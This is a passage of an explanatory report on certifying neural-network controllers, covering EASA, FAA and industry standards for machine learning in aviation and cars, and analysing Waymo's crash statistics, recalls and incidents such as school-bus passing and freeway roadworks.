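None of this is binding law yet. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, as EASA (2026) confirms in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, leaves reinforcement learning for later. Public comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation,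 was also still to come.

EASA is updating its guidance faster than its rules. In June 2026 it released a draft that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 automation, with comments open until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The mefby post describes two ideas in the draft that are directly relevant to backup controllers. The first, "delegated oversight", would let an independent system replace the human supervisor. The second would let a network that makes flying safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where its failure could have the most catastrophic effects.

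### The joint standard and the American approach

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for American and European aviation, have been working on a shared standard for machine learning since 2019. It is named ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard adds a stage for data and training to the usual development process. Developers first specify, train and verify the network, then install it and verify it again as part of the aircraft system. Existing standards still cover the conventional software and hardware.

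The first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples, don't change after installation and have an assurance level no higher than C, according to committee slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). It therefore excludes reinforcement learning, the method used to train all five controllers in the table above. It would also exclude Phan and colleagues' controller, which keeps learning in service.

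The standard is late as well. The committee's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

The FAA prefers to decide case by case what evidence is needed. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency is concerned about the joint standard's emphasis on the development process and wants more direct evaluation of the finished network. It has asked developers to set requirements for the network's precision, expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to changes in input, and to show that their data cover the whole range of valid inputs. Engineers can do this fairly directly for a network with a few measured inputs, but not for one that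 takes camera images as input.

Another route is to argue for a system's safety from a few broad properties instead of following every objective in DO-178C. In a technical report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues applied this approach to a system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. They used safety assessments at several levels to identify failures specific to machine learning. Their report provides a method for building the argument but doesn't approve the system for use.

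### Standards for cars and industrial plants

For cars, the closest counterpart is ISO/PAS 8800. The International Organization for Standardization published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. Developers following it derive safety requirements for an AI component from those of the whole car, manage the training data accordingly, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep monitoring the component after release. According to Fink and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 and two broader standards documents on neural networks and AI recommend formal verification for high-risk systems.

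UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020 and last revised in 2023. Koopman led the drafting of the first version. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, backed by evidence and open to independent assessment. It lists hazards and mistakes that the argument must address, but sets no maximum crash rate and doesn't require a particular test. A company can therefore combine proofs, road tests and backup controllers, but a passenger can't tell from compliance alone how often the car will fail.

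Factories and chemical plants have less guidance. Fink and colleagues note that IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, doesn't cover the use of neural networks in the systems that shut a plant down in an emergency. This omission matters less if a network handles normal operation and a separate conventional system performs the shutdown. CERN's cooling tower is a good candidate for that arrangement.

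### Functions close to approval

The clearest regulatory success so far is a small one, a Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a calculation that needed far more computing power. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show that the network meets the rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved document. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe this as an agreed method of compliance, which comes before approval of a finished product for installation.

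The function has assurance level D, the lowest level at which a failure has any effect on safety, because the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins chose the function for that reason. At level D, DO-178C doesn't require code coverage or tracing code to detailed requirements, so the project avoided two of the requirements that fit neural networks worst.

The Swiss company Daedalean has a more demanding project, in which neural networks detect other aircraft in camera images and alert the pilot. Daedalean sought level C approval for two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. By June 2025 regulators had completed two of four audits, and the company expected approval by the end of that year, according to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025). In October AOPA, an American pilots' association, reported that no safety-critical AI had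 yet been certified for civil aviation. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to approve systems that warn of a runway overrun first, followed by traffic detection.

All of these functions advise or warn a pilot, who still flies the aircraft. If a network issued the flight-control commands and no independent system could reliably stop it, it could cause a catastrophic failure. It would therefore need level A evidence, and neither EASA's current guidance nor the first edition of ED-324 explains how to provide that.

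## The safety record of driverless cars

Neural networks already drive taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, though no aviation regulator has yet approved one to fly an airliner. The largest American fleet belongs to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Unlike most of its rivals, Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate how often its cars crash.

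### What drives a Waymo car

Each Waymo car carries cameras, LiDAR, radar and a detailed map of its area. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network combines the sensor readings into a list of objects and a set of learned features. A slower network, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car. The full networks are too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones to copy them.

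Trained networks therefore do most of the processing that turns sensor data into a planned path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer that checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. This layer resembles the monitor in run-time assurance. However, it is partly AI, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the networks, and Waymo doesn't say in either of its two descriptions how often the layer blocks a path. The car can also send questions to remote staff.

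The safety record covers all these parts together, so it can't show how safely the network would drive alone. Waymo doubts that a network alone would be enough, although its scaling study found that networks drive better with more training computation. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models, with trillions of parameters, hallucinate.

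### Waymo's crash figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles |
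|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo | 13 | 287 | 0.05 (0.03–0.08) | 1.06 |

Waymo published the rates. The counts are calculated from those rates and Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals are calculated from the counts using Waymo's statistical method, which treats crashes as independent.

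Three serious crashes are so few that chance could noticeably affect the estimated reduction. If human drivers would have had 58, the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 85% to 99%. The count may also rise. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report confirms a serious injury or death, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Even if six more crashes turned out to be serious, the total would be 84% below the human figure.

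Figures that Waymo published for the period to December 2025 imply that its cars had about three serious crashes, compared with 38 expected for human drivers. Its cars then drove another 100 million miles with no new confirmed case, while human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. But recent crashes are the most likely to be missing a police report, so the lack of new cases is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems.

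The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections instead of the 404 that human drivers would have had, two single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72, and 88 rear-end injury crashes instead of 169. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

### The insurers' count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, separately compared driverless cars with human drivers from July 2021 to December 2024. The main difficulty was that companies had to report almost any contact between a driverless car and something else, while human drivers often don't report even crashes that injure someone. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

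Researchers started with 1,692 federal reports, merged duplicates into 977 incidents, and removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. They judged that 22% of the remaining 736 were, or might be, serious enough to report. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
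|---|---|---|---|
| All that people would report | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo's cars had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes.

In the two-vehicle crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind 13 times, and a Waymo hit another vehicle from behind twice. They thought that a Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. A network can brake less abruptly to reduce the risk of being hit from behind, but that risk also depends on the driver behind.

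The judgements about which crashes were reportable were subjective, and some crash descriptions were vague or partly blacked out. Teoh and colleagues counted every doubtful Waymo case as reportable, which makes Waymo look worse. They also warn that nobody can keep reading every report by hand as fleets grow. They want regulators to require mileage by month and location, standard injury codes and one clear record per crash. The president of IIHS says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

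### Disputes about the comparison

The human benchmark depends heavily on which streets it covers. Waymo uses police records for the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also assumes that 32% are not reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment and used the whole urban area, which for San Francisco includes Oakland.

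| San Francisco, injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's analysis | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues' analysis | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |

One of the two human crash rates is more than five times the other. Adjusting for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from the difference between dense city streets and the wider region. Waymo's choice of streets seems fairer, since its taxis mostly drive in dense areas. But even if Waymo's broad count of its own injury crashes is compared with the lower human rate, which is unfair to Waymo, its cars' crash rate is 47% below that of human drivers.

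Teoh and colleagues say that replacing typical drivers with cars that crash less than average would reduce crashes, but that this doesn't make the cars "safe", because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Researchers can't calculate careful drivers' crash rate directly because nobody has a good record of how many miles they drive. If careful drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, the benchmark would fall from 58 to 29, still almost ten times Waymo's count.

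Road type is a bigger gap in the evidence. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare. Its five areas also get little or no snow. The results therefore describe city streets in mild climates and can't support claims about driving on freeways or in snowy winters.

Waymo's cars often travel empty, so fewer people can get hurt. In Teoh and colleagues' study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside. Empty seats can't explain most of the difference, however, because airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag opened fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

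Critics also object that remote staff help with the driving. Staff answer queries from the car, and Waymo says an outside audit found its programme in line with industry practice. The crash rate still applies to passengers, who ride with this help. But the help makes the record weaker evidence about neural networks, because nobody outside the company can tell how many crashes the staff prevented.

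Waymo also runs the main analysis itself, and it has an interest in the result. But it bases the method on peer-reviewed papers and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher quoted in Waymo's *From the road* (2026), says that the consistency between cities strengthens the conclusions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

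None of these studies is fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage for all of them and took part in the insurance study. But serious crashes would be difficult to hide, because companies must report them to federal regulators, and the other people involved, their insurers and the police usually know about them too.

### Deaths and the aviation target

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. They have been in at least one fatal crash. According to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a car travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several vehicles stopped at a red light in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, including an empty Waymo. One person died, and no controller in the Waymo could have done much to prevent the crash.

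In Teoh and colleagues' study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a rough estimate for Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be six fatal crashes. Waymo has had three confirmed serious or fatal crashes. If all three had been fatal, the difference from six could easily be chance, because a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. If only one was fatal, the difference is less likely to be chance, because such a fleet would have one or fewer about 2% of the time. The evidence on deaths is therefore encouraging but much weaker than the evidence on injuries.

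The hourly rates in the table assume an average speed of 30 miles per hour, as in the earlier comparison of road and aviation figures. City taxis are probably slower, and at 15 miles per hour all the road figures would halve.

| Event | Rate per hour |
|---|---|
| Serious or fatal crash, human drivers in Waymo's areas | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Serious or fatal crash, Waymo | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Same, upper end of the 95% interval | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
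| Aviation limit, a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Aviation limit, a catastrophic failure | 10⁻⁹ |

Waymo's cars are about 1.3 nines better than human drivers by this measure. They would need about half a nine more to match the middle aviation limit and two and a half more to match the strictest. The comparison understates Waymo's safety, because Waymo's figure includes crashes that other drivers caused.

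The 3 billion failure-free hours needed to establish the strictest rate amount to 90 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Waymo said in June 2026 that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, covering that distance would take about 430 years.

### Companies without comparable data

No comparable crash rate exists for Tesla's robotaxis. Axios reports in *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) that American operators must disclose crashes, but most don't disclose mileage. A company with 20 crashes in 50 million miles and one with 20 in 500,000 would therefore look the same in the federal data. Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla certified that the car meets federal standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit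 does not cover how often the car crashes.

The American reporting order doesn't cover Chinese operators such as Baidu when they drive in China, so their figures can't go in the same table. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report in the United States. This comparison can show whether one type of crash makes up an unusually large share of a fleet's crashes, but not how often the fleet crashes.

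### Stopped school buses

Crash statistics miss dangerous behaviour that injures no one. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, with red lights flashing and a stop arm extended. American drivers generally have to wait until the lights go off.

Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars were designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path.

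School buses stop on American streets every weekday, so the scene was ordinary. The conflict between two familiar rules was unusual, and it appeared only after engineers changed something else. This fits Boiten's complaint that changes to a learned system can have effects far from where engineers intended them, although Waymo doesn't say whether the change involved retraining a network.

Waymo updated the software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations for illegally passing school buses and no collisions. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but Waymo considered its fix sufficient and kept operating.

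The problem came back, at least once for a different reason. A preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one case in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus, then sent remote staff a query about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

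In this case the car's first response was right, and the human backup made the situation worse. A better-trained network might not have needed help. But the system also followed the human's wrong answer despite flashing lights in front of it, which is a design problem that more driving data alone may not fix.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the company said its fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update didn't eliminate the behaviour, but it may have made it less frequent, because the original fault was on the road for only about two months before the fix and the period afterwards was probably much longer. The total count is hidden, so outsiders can't calculate the rate before and after the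 fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March.

### Roadworks and floods

Waymo's cars also failed at freeway roadworks, both before and after a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day, in which the cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars identify closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

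Waymo says the system sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars and had updated all of them by 29 June. The new software also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which is a cautious response that doesn't depend on interpreting the zone's whole layout.

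These incidents support the critics' claim that machines in the open world keep meeting situations their training didn't prepare them for. Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles by then, but few of them were on freeways, so its record gave little evidence of how its cars would handle freeway roadworks.

Floods exposed a different weakness, in how a car responds to a hazard it has detected. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. As a first remedy, Waymo narrowed the operating domain of 3,791 cars that day, keeping them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

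### When stopping or moving is the wrong fallback

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 was unusual because so many cars needed help at once. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests came too fast for a team sized for ordinary days, when requests are more spread out. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less help, a change that only another large power cut can properly test.

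On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the standard response was to pull over, so the car dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

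Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback after a minor collision, but here it caused harm because the car's software had assessed the situation incorrectly. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a crash. The company had already stopped driverless service, and General Motors ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024, so the road record can't show whether the fix would have worked. NHTSA also penalised Cruise for failing to report the crash fully, which shows that crash data depend on what companies disclose.

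A car can also cause harm by staying still. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes an incident in Scottsdale, Arizona, in which a Waymo stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out and stayed there until emergency workers lifted the car. A backup that always stops the car would have helped the pedestrian in San Francisco but hurt the passenger in Scottsdale. To choose correctly, the car has to detect a person under or against it, where its sensors may work poorly.

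### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation within days (NHTSA, 2026), as did the National Transportation Safety Board separately. By Waymo's account, she ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle, and the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports Waymo's claim that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

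That claim comes from Waymo's own model, but a faster reaction is plausible, since a computer doesn't need the second or so that people take to move a foot to the brake. However, NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. A careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars might have been going slower before the girl appeared. A controller can react faster than a person and still be worse at anticipating danger.

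The regulator has also investigated Avride, a smaller company, after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that the cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow or stationary ones and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. Every car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat, but the monitors did not prevent the crashes. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles for the lane-changing fault. The crashes happened in common traffic situations, so Waymo's low crash rate can't be taken as typical of network-driven cars.

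### One fault in every car

A fault shared by every car can cause as many failures on average as many drivers' separate mistakes, but those failures are more likely to happen in clusters.

Suppose a fleet has 3,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 3,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any day. If the failures are independent, the fleet averages one a day, and the chance of more than ten on the same day is about one in 100 million. Suppose instead that all the cars share a fault, and a condition such as a city-wide power cut triggers it on one day in 3,000. The average is still one failure a day, but all 3,000 cars fail together about once every eight years. Emergency services, remote staff and hospitals could cope with the first pattern but not the second.

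Real faults fall between these extremes, because a car with a fault fails only when it meets the situation that triggers it. The seven cars that entered freeway roadworks on 18 May are an example. A few thousand ordinary drivers would probably not have made that mistake seven times in one day, since many would have noticed the cones and others would have followed the car ahead.

Shared faults also make the crash statistics less certain than their intervals suggest. The intervals are calculated as if crashes were independent and one controller had driven all 271.3 million miles, but Waymo has changed its software many times. Waymo says that combining releases is normal practice in road safety research and that splitting the miles into smaller groups reduces statistical power. Both points are fair, but the combined rate is an average over past releases and may not apply to a new one. The August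 2025 release, for example, passed the company's safety process with the school bus fault in it.

A large fleet can test each release fairly quickly against common outcomes. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would drive 32 million miles on one release in eight weeks. With no serious-injury crash in those miles, the 3/p rule would support a rate below about 0.09 per million miles, less than half the human benchmark. Showing a fatal crash rate below the human figure of 2.2 per 100 million miles would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. That is 34 weeks of driving, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software by then.

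The same uniformity makes repair much faster. Waymo decided on the school bus update on 30 October 2025 and had installed it in every affected car by 17 November, but no authority could retrain 3,000 human drivers in 18 days. Whether uniformity benefits a fleet overall depends on how many failures occur before engineers notice a fault and on whether the repair works. The school bus update didn't end the incidents, and the first measures for freeway roadworks failed within a month.
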